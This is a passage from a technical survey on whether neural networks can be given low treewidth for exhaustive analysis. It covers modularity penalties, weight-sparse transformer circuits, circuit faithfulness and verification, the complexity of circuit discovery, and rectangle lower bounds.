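| Brain-inspired | 2-layer transformer, linear regression | error 0.00008 → 0.00018 | Q from 0.09 to 0.16 |
| Cluster penalty, 2024 | one 64 by 64 layer, CIFAR-10 | similar | 1% of weight between clusters at the end |
| Cluster penalty, 2025 | Pythia-70m language model, 4 clusters | no overall decrease reported | 76% → 3% of squared weight between clusters |

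These scores don't measure how many connections remain between modules. For the brain-inspired digit classifier, we can't work out even the share of weight between modules without knowing how many modules there are. A Q of 0.24 means about 26% of the weight is between modules if there are two equal modules, and about 66% if there are ten.

Brain-inspired training gives its clearest results on very small tasks. In one, a network trained to compute two formulas with different inputs split into two separate networks, so s was 0. Another network learned to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points and ended with only six useful hidden neurons. We can calculate from Liu and colleagues' formula for this network that its graph has treewidth 2, if we leave out the small weights that training shrinks but does not remove. The method can also increase error more than the table suggests. On a third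 formula, the average error was about ten times that of ordinary training. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method works on larger problems, and the resulting connections can vary a lot with the random starting weights.

A penalty on connection length could lower treewidth even without producing modules. Suppose a network has L layers, counting inputs and outputs, each layer is a row of neurons, and every remaining connection joins positions at most r places apart. Bags that hold r + 1 neighbouring positions from every layer then give a width of at most L(r + 1) − 1. With six layers and r = 4, that is 29, however long the rows are. But the penalty only discourages long connections, and a few hundred of them could raise the treewidth again. In the digit classifier, each image and hidden layer was also arranged as a two-dimensional sheet, for which bags built this way would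 have to be much larger.

The cluster penalty gives the best scores, but it applies to only one weight matrix at a time. In the CIFAR-10 network, setting the remaining weights between clusters to zero would split the 64 by 64 layer into four blocks of treewidth 16. But the matrix before it, which connects 4,096 values to the same 64 neurons, stays dense after training, so the treewidth of the whole network is still at least 64. Clustering every matrix might not solve this. If two consecutive matrices with perfect scores group the neurons between them differently, the groups overlap and the network stays connected.

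Before fine-tuning, Pythia-70m had 24% of its squared weight inside four clusters, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Golechha and colleagues raised this to 97% with two rounds of fine-tuning. The model's feed-forward matrices connect 512 values to 2,048 neurons. Cutting such a matrix cleanly into four equal blocks would reduce its treewidth from 512 to 128, still far above the limit of 35 for binary values.

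### Modules in the weights and modules in function

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), which extends brain-inspired training to reinforcement learning, distinguishes structural from functional modularity. A network is structurally modular if its neurons form groups with many connections within them and few between them, and functionally modular if different groups do different jobs. A tree decomposition can use only structural modularity, because it has to allow for every value a connection might carry.

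Modules that look separate often don't function independently. After brain-inspired training, the network for addition modulo 59 had three visibly separate modules, but removing any one of them cut its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so all three contribute to the answer. An algorithm could process each module separately but would still have to combine their results at the outputs.

Golechha and colleagues tested whether one module of a language model was enough on its own by switching off the other three. In the ordinary model, no single module was enough for about 30% of the test samples, compared with about 1% in the modular model. This helps someone trying to understand the model, but it covers just the samples tested. An exhaustive analysis could ignore the other modules only after proving that they make no difference for any input in the region, and that proof would itself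 require an exhaustive analysis.

Weak connections between modules are easier to handle. We can set them to zero, analyse the parts, and add a bound on the error, as with rounding. If neuron values lie between 0 and 1, removing connections changes a neuron's sum by at most the total absolute weight removed. For the 64 by 64 layer, this is about 1% of the total weight if the remainder is spread evenly. For Pythia-70m it could be much more, because the score uses squared weights. With four equal clusters, there are three times as many connections between clusters as inside them. If all crossing weights are equal in size, and so are all inside weights, a 3.4% share of squared weight makes each crossing weight about 11% as large as an inside weight. Together, the crossing weights can contribute a third as much to a neuron's sum as the inside ones, and later layers may amplify the error.

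Modules may also exist in directions that don't correspond to single neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for modules that appear only after a rotation, which replaces a layer's values with weighted sums of them. A tree decomposition can't normally use such modules. After a ReLU layer, each rotated value may depend on every neuron in the layer, so adding the rotated values to the graph creates a new dense layer.

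The running representation that a transformer keeps for each token is a possible exception. No ReLU acts on it directly, so one can often build the rotation into the matrices before and after it without changing the model's output. Any weight that becomes exactly zero then drops out of the network graph. But each rotated value is a sum of many original values, so it may need more bits, which could cancel the gain from a smaller treewidth.

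## Can the circuit for a single task be analysed exhaustively?

A network that can't be cut into small parts may still contain a small *circuit*, the part that carries out one task. The clearest examples come from transformers trained to have very few nonzero weights. We can analyse one of their circuits on every possible text of 256 tokens in a few thousand steps. But this analysis applies to the circuit with the rest of the network frozen, and to show that the network behaves the same way we have to analyse the whole network.

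### Training with one weight in a thousand

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The models started dense, and the share of nonzero weights fell gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

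The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, or remembering whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. Its nodes are single neurons, single numbers in a query, key or value, and single channels of the *residual stream* (the running representation of each token) where a layer reads or writes them. Its edges are the nonzero weights between these nodes. An optimiser learned which nodes to delete, subject to a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. Each deleted node was fixed at its mean value over the training data.

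At equal pretraining loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. Making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions, while widening a model with the number of nonzero weights held fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions. The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors work best on dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

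Sparse training doesn't give the whole model a small treewidth. The procedure is designed to leave every neuron and attention channel with at least four nonzero weights, and random graphs have high treewidth with fewer connections per node than that. Attention alone raises the treewidth of the unrolled graph to at least 128 for a context of 256 tokens. An exhaustive analysis, if one is possible, would therefore have to be of the circuits rather than the whole model.

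### The string-closing circuit

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two stages:

- In the first feed-forward layer, two neurons read two channels of the residual stream and write to two others. Channel 985 becomes positive at any opening quote. Channel 460 becomes positive at a double quote and negative at a single quote.
- In layer 10, an attention head uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head gives most of its weight to the opening quote and copies the type of quote to channel 83.

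The feed-forward layer accounts for six nodes (two reads, two neurons and two writes) and six edges. The head accounts for the other six nodes (two reads, a query, a key, a value and a write) and three edges.

These nine edges leave the graph in four pieces, because some values move without passing through a weight. The residual stream carries channels 985 and 460 from one layer to the other, which adds two edges. The attention step multiplies the key by the query and uses the result to scale the output, which adds two more. The graph is now connected and has 12 vertices and 13 edges, two more edges than a tree of that size, so its treewidth is 2.

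The circuit unrolled over n tokens has ten nodes for each token, plus one query node and one output node at the last token. The copies for different tokens are connected only through the query and output nodes. If we remove those two nodes, each remaining piece has a single cycle, so it has treewidth 2. Putting them back adds at most 2, so the unrolled graph has treewidth at most 4, however long the text is.

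The constraint graph is less favourable, because the head's output depends on every key and value. With 256 tokens, these form a clique of 514 variables together with the query and the output. But the query is constant, so two running sums can replace the clique, as in any head of this kind. No earlier attention head belongs to the circuit, so the key and value at each position depend only on the token there. If token x has attention weight w(x) before normalisation and value v(x), the sums after s tokens are Aₛ, the total of w(x)v(x), and Bₛ, the total of w(x), and the head's final output is A/B. A tree decomposition then needs bags of only four variables, such as {xₛ, Aₛ₋₁, Bₛ₋₁, Aₛ} followed by {xₛ, Aₛ, Bₛ₋₁, Bₛ}, so the treewidth is 3 for a text of any length.

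The number of bits is now the larger problem. The model has a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, so a token takes 11 bits. With 16 bits for each sum, the algorithm would have to consider 2^43 combinations of a token and two sums at every position. But if the model's choice depends only on whether the output exceeds some threshold θ, one sum is enough. Since B is always positive, A/B is greater than θ exactly when

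Σ w(xₛ)(v(xₛ) − θ) > 0.

Counting the texts that satisfy this requires considering 2^27 (about 134 million) combinations per position. Finding the worst text is much easier, because each token contributes to the sum independently of the others. We compute the contribution of each of the 2,048 tokens once and choose the most harmful one allowed at each position. This covers all 2^2,816 (about 10^847) texts of 256 tokens.

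As an invented example, suppose that θ is 0, that an opening double quote has weight 150 and value 1, and that the most harmful of the other permitted tokens has weight 1 and value −0.1. A text with one double quote and 255 other tokens then has a sum of at least 150 − 25.5 = 124.5, so the circuit would be right on every such text. With a constant query, however, the order of the earlier tokens does not affect the sum. If a string in single quotes comes before the current string in double quotes, the opening single quote lowers the sum while the opening double quote raises it, and the circuit could fail unless the token that closed the first string offsets its opening quote.

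### Counting brackets

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, using an average instead of a single important token. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a value channel of a head in layer 2. The head's query is close to zero, so it gives every token the same weight, and its output is the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. A head in layer 4 uses this average as its query and applies a threshold, so the model predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

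If we treat the bracket detector as a switch, we need to know only the number of opening brackets and the length of the text. For texts of up to 256 tokens there are 33,152 such pairs, so a small table covers every such text. Even without the table, we can see that no threshold works for all lengths, because one opening bracket in 20 tokens and two in 40 both give an average of 1/20, although the first list may be flat and the second nested.

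Gao and colleagues used the same reasoning about the circuit to predict two kinds of failure, and they then found both in the full model, with nothing deleted. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list made the model close the list with two brackets. When a nested list was long enough, the average fell too low and the model closed it with only one bracket. These successful predictions are good evidence that the circuit reflects how the model does this task.

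The circuit for variable types is harder to reduce to running sums. One head copies the variable's name to the token that shows its type. A later head uses the name as its query to find that token. The later head's query depends on the text, so the algorithm would have to guess its value at the start, keep the guess in every bag, and check it at the end. The first head also operates at many positions, with a separate query at each.

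Gao and colleagues tested how much information the nodes carry by replacing every node in their circuits with a step function that has only two outputs. The average task loss rose from 0.15 to between about 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the model, while guessing between two tokens gives a loss of 0.69. Some tasks can therefore still be done with one bit per value, but others need more. For example, the channel that measures nesting depth takes three meaningful values: outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list.

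### What the circuit leaves out

A theorem about one of these circuits applies to a network in which every other node has a constant value, but in the real network those nodes vary with the input. The string-closing circuit's two neurons, query-key channel and value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9. To analyse these four components inside the network, we would have to include the other 32 edges, then the nodes at their far ends, and so on back to the input.

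The other circuits are more heavily connected to the rest of the network. The six main channels for counting brackets have 283 edges to it, and the simplified account of that circuit omits 59 attention channels and neurons that have another 1,217. The seven channels for variable types have 100 edges.

Gao and colleagues checked that their circuits matter by deleting them from the full model, which severely damaged its performance on the tasks. But they acknowledge that the circuits don't meet a stricter standard called *causal scrubbing*, which requires a circuit to still work when each irrelevant node's value is replaced with its value on any other text, not only with its mean. Even the constant query is an approximation. Holding the query constant in the full model raised the loss by an average of 0.000026 per token on the training distribution, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to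 zero, but the increase on the worst input could be much larger.

### Can pruning find a circuit that isn't there?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the method on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked understandable. But several tests suggested that the circuits did not show how the models worked.

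Drori used pruning to search for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The resulting circuit had about 30 nodes and was over 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore produce a behaviour that the original model never learned.

Pruning can also change what individual parts do. One attention head focused on the name in the sentence in the full model, but gave every token equal weight in the pruned circuit. Another node separated questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

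The most serious problem for exhaustive analysis arose with sentences containing two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the names had different genders. On these sentences, a circuit can predict the right pronoun either by finding the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those found the second rule. That rule always fails when both names have the same gender, whereas the full model was right on 81% of such sentences. An exhaustive analysis of a circuit that uses this rule would prove that the circuit fails on all same-gender sentences, but that conclusion would not hold for the full model.

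Part of the problem is a normalisation step that rescales the values before the output. Deleting nodes shrinks the total, so this step amplifies the few that remain. When Drori kept the original scale, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

Drori's experiments set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their mean. Drori thinks using the mean might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes. The results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. A reply to Drori's post suggests a tougher test, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to switch off to make the circuit perform as badly as possible.

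The choice of extraction method matters even without such failures. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs. They extracted three kinds of circuit, from a compact core to a wider graph that includes the surrounding connections. The circuits of a dense and a sparse model shared few connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. Their top ten attention heads overlapped heavily, but the overlap fell sharply once Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random. A treewidth calculated for a task's circuit therefore applies only to the graph that one extraction method produced, and another method may give a different graph.

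One way to avoid choosing a task is to study single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) removes one weight at a time and records where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, and the paper tests that rule on new text. The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose rules held up reliably.

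| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable rule. Even a rule that passes has to account for only three-quarters of a weight's effect on sampled text, so it can't justify ignoring the weight on all other inputs.

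### Circuits from other kinds of model

Two recent methods avoid the computation needed to train with sparse weights, but neither removes the gap between circuit and network. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary trained model and approximates each weight matrix W by a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each column of A, with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few values and writes to a few others. The method works on single matrices in models with up to 27 billion weights and, after further training of the nonzero entries, on all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small at once. At equal accuracy, its circuits usually needed fewer edges than those of the methods it was compared with. But AB is only approximately equal to W, so a proof about the factorised model doesn't automatically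 apply to the original.

A replacement can also be simpler than the computation it stands for. *Cross-layer transcoders* are networks trained to imitate a model's feed-forward layers using units that are easier to understand. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a Boolean toy model to show that they can turn a computation with many successive steps into a sum of one-step computations. The outputs match, but the graph is different, so its treewidth may be different too.

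Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Each feed-forward layer of their main model has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active for any token. They looked for circuits for 15 individual predictions, and 14 of these needed no more than 50 neurons, with a median of 12. But each circuit explains the prediction for one prompt, and a different prompt activates different neurons. An analysis of every input has to include all the neurons that any input can activate, so this kind of sparsity doesn't lower the treewidth of the network graph.

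### Circuits with proofs

Verification tools can prove that a circuit agrees with its network, at least over a limited region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define two guarantees, each with a tolerance δ:

- *Input robustness* fixes the discarded nodes at chosen constants. The circuit's output must then stay within δ of the network's for every input in a region, such as all images within a small distance of certain examples.
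- *Patching robustness* fixes the input to one of a set of examples. The discarded nodes may then take any combination of values that some input in the region would produce, and the circuit's output must still stay within δ of the network's output on the example.

The second guarantee addresses the objection to freezing nodes at their means, but only for the chosen examples. Neither covers every possible input.

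To check input robustness, Hadad and colleagues join the network to a copy of the circuit that receives the same input, then use a verifier to determine whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the network and the copy receive separate inputs, and the network supplies the values of the discarded nodes. The experiments use α-β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on image classifiers that are standard in verification research, and do not cover language models. Circuits found by testing samples stopped agreeing with the network under extremely small changes, while the new circuits were proven to keep agreeing with it.

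This check can be hard for the junction tree algorithm even when the circuit is small. The combined graph contains the whole network, so its treewidth is at least k, the treewidth of the network. It is at most 2k + 1, because we can put each copied neuron in the same bags as the original. With b bits per value, a table may need 2^(2b(k+1)) rows, even if the circuit has only 12 nodes.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal. Their example is a network with two binary inputs and six components: v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ = 0. Here ⊕ is "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six components with ⊕, and the result is always x₂.

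| Type of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No other faithful circuit is smaller | v₁ |

The second example shows why removing one component at a time can mislead. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} gives the wrong answer if we remove only v₂ or only v₃. But v₂ and v₃ cancel, so we can remove both together.

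A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of verifier calls proportional to the logarithm of the network's size, while the method for locally minimal circuits may need a number proportional to the square of the size. For 10,000 components, that is roughly 14 calls compared with 100 million. If adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, every locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal. If a group of components could be removed from a locally minimal circuit while keeping it faithful, putting back all but one of them would give a faithful circuit with just one component missing, which local minimality rules out.

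### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this question for ordinary feed-forward networks. A circuit is *sufficient* if it gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are absent. In a local question, the circuit must be sufficient on one known input, and in a global question it must be sufficient on every input.

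| Question | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | polynomial | open |

The difference between the first two entries may explain why some circuits look right in tests but fail elsewhere. A search that checks particular inputs solves an easier problem than the one we care about. Adolfi and colleagues also suggest that common methods, which remove one component at a time, succeed because they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which contain at least one essential neuron but may also contain many unnecessary ones.

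Finding a small sufficient circuit is not fixed-parameter tractable under standard assumptions, even when the parameters include the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and bias, and the circuit's own depth, width and size. Approximating the size of the smallest sufficient circuit is also hard. One tractable case is checking whether an output survives the removal of any neurons from a given set H, with the size of H as the parameter, because one can try every subset of H.

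Treewidth is not among their parameters, but when values are short, the junction tree algorithm can use low treewidth to answer the local question. For a network of binary neurons, fix the input and give each neuron three possible states: absent, present with value 0, and present with value 1. Each present neuron must have the value that its remaining inputs produce, and the output must match the network's. The constraint graph is the same as before. If each present neuron adds 1 to the total being minimised, the algorithm finds the smallest sufficient circuit with tables of at most 3^(k+1) rows, where k is now the treewidth of the constraint graph. This limit is 177,147 rows for k = 10 and about 10 billion for k = 20.

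The global question is much harder, because one choice of neurons has to work for every input. Checking a given circuit on every input requires tracking the values in the network and in the circuit together. For k = 10 and binary values, a bag then has up to 2^22 combinations, or about 4 million, which a computer can handle. But the standard method of searching for the circuit must record which *set* of these combinations the inputs can produce for each choice of neurons, and there are 2^(4 million) possible sets.

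## Could a network be designed or trained to have low treewidth?

A network with low treewidth is easy to design, but little information can pass between its parts, so some tasks are impossible for it whatever its weights are.

### The rectangle bound

Suppose a network has binary inputs and a yes-or-no output, and its constraint graph has a tree decomposition of width k. We can copy bags where necessary so that none has more than three neighbours. Some link between two bags then divides the inputs into two groups, each containing at least about a third of them. The two bags share at most k + 1 variables, which have at most 2^(b(k+1)) joint settings if each variable has b bits.

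The shared variables are a separator, so for any one of these settings, whether the inputs on the left fit it doesn't depend on the inputs on the right. The accepted inputs that produce the setting are therefore all the combinations of certain left halves with certain right halves. Mathematicians call such a set a *combinatorial rectangle*. The inputs the network accepts form at most 2^(b(k+1)) rectangles, one for each setting.

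For example, cutting the five-input network of OR and AND gates at h₂ puts the first three inputs on one side and the last two on the other. Five settings of the first three inputs make h₂ equal to 0, and y is then 1 only if x₄ and x₅ are both 1. The other three settings make h₂ equal to 1, and y is then 1 for two settings of x₄ and x₅. The 11 accepted inputs therefore form two rectangles, 5 × 1 and 3 × 2.

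If a function needs at least R rectangles for every balanced split of its inputs, then any network that computes it must have b(k + 1) of at least log₂ R. When a neuron adds up inputs from both sides, its partial sum also crosses the cut, so b must cover the bits of that sum. For circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, *Graph Width Measures for CNF-Encodings with Auxiliary Variables* (Mengel and Wallon, 2020) proves a similar bound on the treewidth of the circuit's graph, up to a constant factor. Mengel and Wallon point out that because a graph measure makes analysis easy, it also strongly limits what a formula or circuit can express.

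### Comparing two strings

The number of rectangles needed to check whether two n-bit strings are equal depends heavily on how the bits are split. If one side has the first string and the other has the second, we need 2^n rectangles. A rectangle that contained both (u, u) and (v, v), for different strings u and v, would also contain (u, v), so each string needs its own rectangle. But if matching bits are on the same side, one rectangle is enough, because the strings are equal exactly when all the pairs on each side match. A chain that compares one pair of bits after another checks equality with very low treewidth.

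This escape fails if the network must compare the strings after a shift that is itself an input. The first bit of one string may then have to match any bit of the other, so no arrangement keeps all the matching bits together. Knop proves in *The Diptych of Communication Complexity Classes in the Best-partition Model* that, for every split into equal halves, the shifted problem is at least as hard as ordinary equality on *n*/8 bits with the strings on opposite sides. The proof averages over the shifts. If one side has *a* of the first string's bits and the other side has *c* of the second string's bits, a shift separates *ac*/*n* matching pairs on average, so some shift separates at least that many.

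The same argument works for the less even splits that a tree decomposition guarantees. For two strings of 1,000 bits, some shift separates at least 221 pairs, so b(k + 1) is at least 221. The largest table therefore has at least 2^221 rows, whether the designer uses many binary neurons or fewer neurons with more bits each.

The next table shows how b(k + 1) must grow for several tasks. The results for counting, permutations and triangles are from Mengel and Wallon.

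| Task | Input bits | Growth of b(k + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Are two n-bit strings equal? | 2n | constant |
| Are at most t of n inputs on, for t up to n/2? | n | log t |
| Are two n-bit strings equal after a given shift? | 2n + log₂ n | n |
| Does an n by n table have exactly one 1 in each row and column? | n² | n |
| Is a graph on n vertices free of triangles? | n(n − 1)/2 | n² |

The last task is a worst case, because the number of bits that must cross is proportional to the number of inputs.

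### Would more neurons help?

The rectangle bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, so adding neurons can't weaken it. Copying the inputs doesn't avoid the bound either. Every Boolean function has a formula whose graph is a tree, provided that each input can appear at as many leaves as necessary. But all copies of an input must have the same value, so an exhaustive analysis has to connect them, which makes the treewidth high again.

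Even with free copies, low treewidth can make a circuit large. De Oliveira Oliveira (2016), in *Size-Treewidth Tradeoffs for Circuits Computing the Element Distinctness Function*, considers circuits that receive m numbers between 1 and m² and check that they are all different. If the numbers take n bits in total, a circuit of treewidth t needs at least

n² / (2^(O(t)) × log n)

connections, up to a constant factor. The proof fixes all the numbers except one. The circuit then has to decide whether the remaining number differs from the others, and depending on what the others are, this can be any of 2^(Ω(n)) different functions, where Ω(n) means at least proportional to n. A circuit of treewidth t that reads the number's bits at l places can produce at most 2^(l × 2^(O(t))) of them, so l must be at least proportional to n / 2^(O(t)). The same holds for each of the m numbers. The bound is strongest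 for a constant t, where the circuit's size must grow almost with the square of the input, and it says nothing useful once t is well above log n.

De Oliveira Oliveira also proves a bound for circuits of size s with one vertex per input, as in a network graph. For a variant of the same task, t × log s must be at least proportional to n / log n, so a circuit of small treewidth would have to be exponentially large. Mengel and Wallon's later bound does not depend on s. They apply it to planar circuits, whose treewidth is at most proportional to √s, to show that a planar circuit that recognises triangle-free graphs needs a number of gates at least proportional to the square of the number of input bits.

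Depth doesn't add much computational power to a low-treewidth network either. *Balancing Bounded Treewidth Circuits* (Jansen and Sarma, 2009) shows that every Boolean circuit of treewidth k and size polynomial in n has an equivalent formula of depth O(k² log n). So if k is small, a shallow formula can compute whatever a network with thousands of layers computes.

Each Boolean function has a minimum treewidth among the circuits that compute it. According to *Circuit Treewidth, Sentential Decision, and Query Compilation* (2017), an algorithm can compute this minimum, which is closely tied to the width of the function's smallest sentential decision diagram, though the relationship involves a triple exponential in one direction.

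### Looking up earlier tokens

Language models constantly retrieve things from earlier in the text, and a single lookup can be done with low treewidth. Suppose that a text has 100,000 tokens and a pointer gives the position of one of them. To check whether that token is a comma, we can go through 100,000 cases of the form "the pointer is p and token p is a comma". Each case is a rectangle for every possible split, so only about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000) have to cross the split. A network can get close to this by sending the pointer to every position, so that each bag holds the 17 pointer bits and a few other values.

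A recurrent network that reads the text before the pointer has to store the whole text in its state, because the pointer could refer to any token. The rectangle bound doesn't require this much memory, and a network that receives the pointer from the start doesn't need it.

A transformer, however, can do a different lookup at every position. With m separate pointers, the same method has to carry up to m × log₂ n bits, or 1,700 for 100 lookups in 100,000 tokens. Sometimes the lookups have enough in common to need fewer bits, but the shifted comparison, which consists of n lookups that all share one short pointer, still needs a number of bits proportional to n. Checking a long quotation against a source at an unknown position is a similar task.

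These limits apply to networks that are right on every input, and allowing a small error rate can make a much lower treewidth possible. For shifted equality, we can choose a prime number p near a million and a number r whose powers, modulo p, repeat after exactly n steps. The fingerprint of a string x is the sum of xᵢ × rⁱ, modulo p. Shifting the string multiplies its fingerprint by a power of r. A network can therefore compute both fingerprints as running sums of about 20 bits, correct one for the shift and compare the two. It accepts every matching pair, and wrongly accepts about one in a million of the others. Low treewidth may therefore allow good average performance on tasks where it rules out perfect accuracy, and an exhaustive analysis could count the errors exactly.

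### Finding the weights

After choosing a graph of low treewidth, a designer still has to find weights for the network. Ganian and colleagues study this problem for quantised ReLU networks in which the inputs, weights, biases and neuron values are all whole numbers from a set of d values. Given the graph and a list of examples, an algorithm must find weights, which may be zero, so that the network gets all but a permitted number of the examples right.

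| Limits on the problem | Difficulty of training |
|---|---|
| One output neuron, no hidden neurons, no errors | NP-hard |
| One hidden layer, at most three connections into or out of any neuron, four examples, no errors | NP-hard |
| Two inputs, one hidden layer, three examples, no errors | NP-hard |
| No hidden neurons, with the number of inputs as the parameter | not fixed-parameter tractable, under standard assumptions |
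| Treewidth, number of inputs and number of outputs as parameters | fixed-parameter tractable |
| Treewidth, number of inputs and number of permitted errors as parameters | fixed-parameter tractable |

In the first row, the network graph is a star, so its treewidth is only 1. The proof uses the problem of choosing sets from a given family so that every element belongs to exactly one chosen set. Each set has an input, whose weight is 1 if the set is chosen and 0 if it is not. A few examples force the neuron to output 1 only if at least two inputs with weight 1 are on. Each element then has two examples of its own. The first turns on the inputs for all the sets that contain the element and requires an output of 0, so at most one of these sets can be chosen. The second also turns on a spare input and requires an output of 1, so at least one of them must be chosen.

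Analysing a finished neuron of this kind is easy, because we need only one running sum. In training, the same weights have to work for all the examples, so an algorithm that goes through the inputs one by one needs a separate running sum for each example. With 1,000 examples, a bag holds 1,000 running sums instead of one.

These sums could also grow very large if a neuron has many inputs. The paper avoids this with its lemma that some solution has a limited number of nonzero weights into each neuron. Suppose there is only one example, and five inputs contribute +1, +1, +1, −1 and −1 to a neuron's sum. If we add them in the order +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, the running total is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The contributions added between two equal totals cancel out, so we can set their weights to zero, and in this case keep only the first input.

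With p different examples, each input contributes a list of p numbers. By Steinitz's lemma, we can order the lists so that the running totals stay small for all the examples at once. The number of possible lists of small whole numbers is finite, so if a neuron has enough inputs, some list of totals must repeat, and we can again remove the inputs between the repeats. The full proof also has to allow for the ReLU and for sums outside the permitted range. The limit is generous, at about 31,000 nonzero weights per neuron for binary values and three different examples.

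The positive results in the table are of little practical use so far. A network with α binary inputs has up to 2^α different examples, or 1,024 for ten inputs, and the exponent of the running time grows with a power of 2^α. A network with so few inputs is also easy to analyse without a tree decomposition, since we can try all 1,024 examples. Ganian and colleagues report no experiments, and they leave open whether small numbers of inputs and outputs might be enough without low treewidth.

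For real-valued weights, Brand, Ganian and Rocton prove in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* that optimal weights can be found in polynomial time for any ReLU network of fixed size in which each hidden neuron feeds only one other neuron. Multiplying by a positive number before a ReLU has the same effect as multiplying after it, so we can move the magnitude of each later weight back towards the inputs until all the weights beyond the first layer are 1 or −1. Each neuron in the first layer divides the examples, with a flat boundary, into those that activate it and those that don't, so the algorithm can go through all the possible divisions. But 1,000 examples with ten inputs each can be divided this way in about 5 × 10^23 ways.

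A network in which each hidden neuron feeds only one other neuron has low treewidth if it has few inputs. The hidden neurons and outputs form a collection of trees, so adding all n inputs to every bag of their tree decomposition gives a width of at most n + 1. We can give any network this shape without losing expressive power by copying each hidden neuron once for every neuron it feeds, although the number of copies can grow exponentially with depth.

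The same paper uses treewidth directly for networks without ReLUs, whose neurons output their weighted sums unchanged. It shows how to train such a network in polynomial time if one can group some of its neurons into connected blocks, one for each input and output, so that an input's block touches an output's block exactly when that input can reach that output. When the treewidth is bounded, an algorithm can find these blocks in linear time.

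All these theorems are about finding the best possible weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, isn't guaranteed to find them but often finds good ones, so the hardness results don't show that networks with low treewidth are hard to train in practice.

### Choosing the connections before training

With both modularity penalties and sparse training, the connections that survive depend on the training process, and neither method reliably gives low treewidth. It is safer to choose a low-treewidth graph first and train only the weights on it. The sparse networks that Biswas and colleagues built from Ramanujan graphs show that training on a fixed pattern can work well, but Ramanujan graphs have high treewidth, which makes them unsuitable for exhaustive analysis.

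One option is to put narrow layers between wide ones, as in the alternating networks described earlier. Ganian and colleagues draw such a network but did not train it. However, all the information the network uses about its input has to pass through each narrow layer. Ten binary neurons might be enough for the last layers of a digit classifier, but the first narrow layer still has to take in all 784 pixels. If the pixels and weights are binary, each of its ten running sums can take 785 values, which gives 785^10, or about 9 × 10^28, joint settings.

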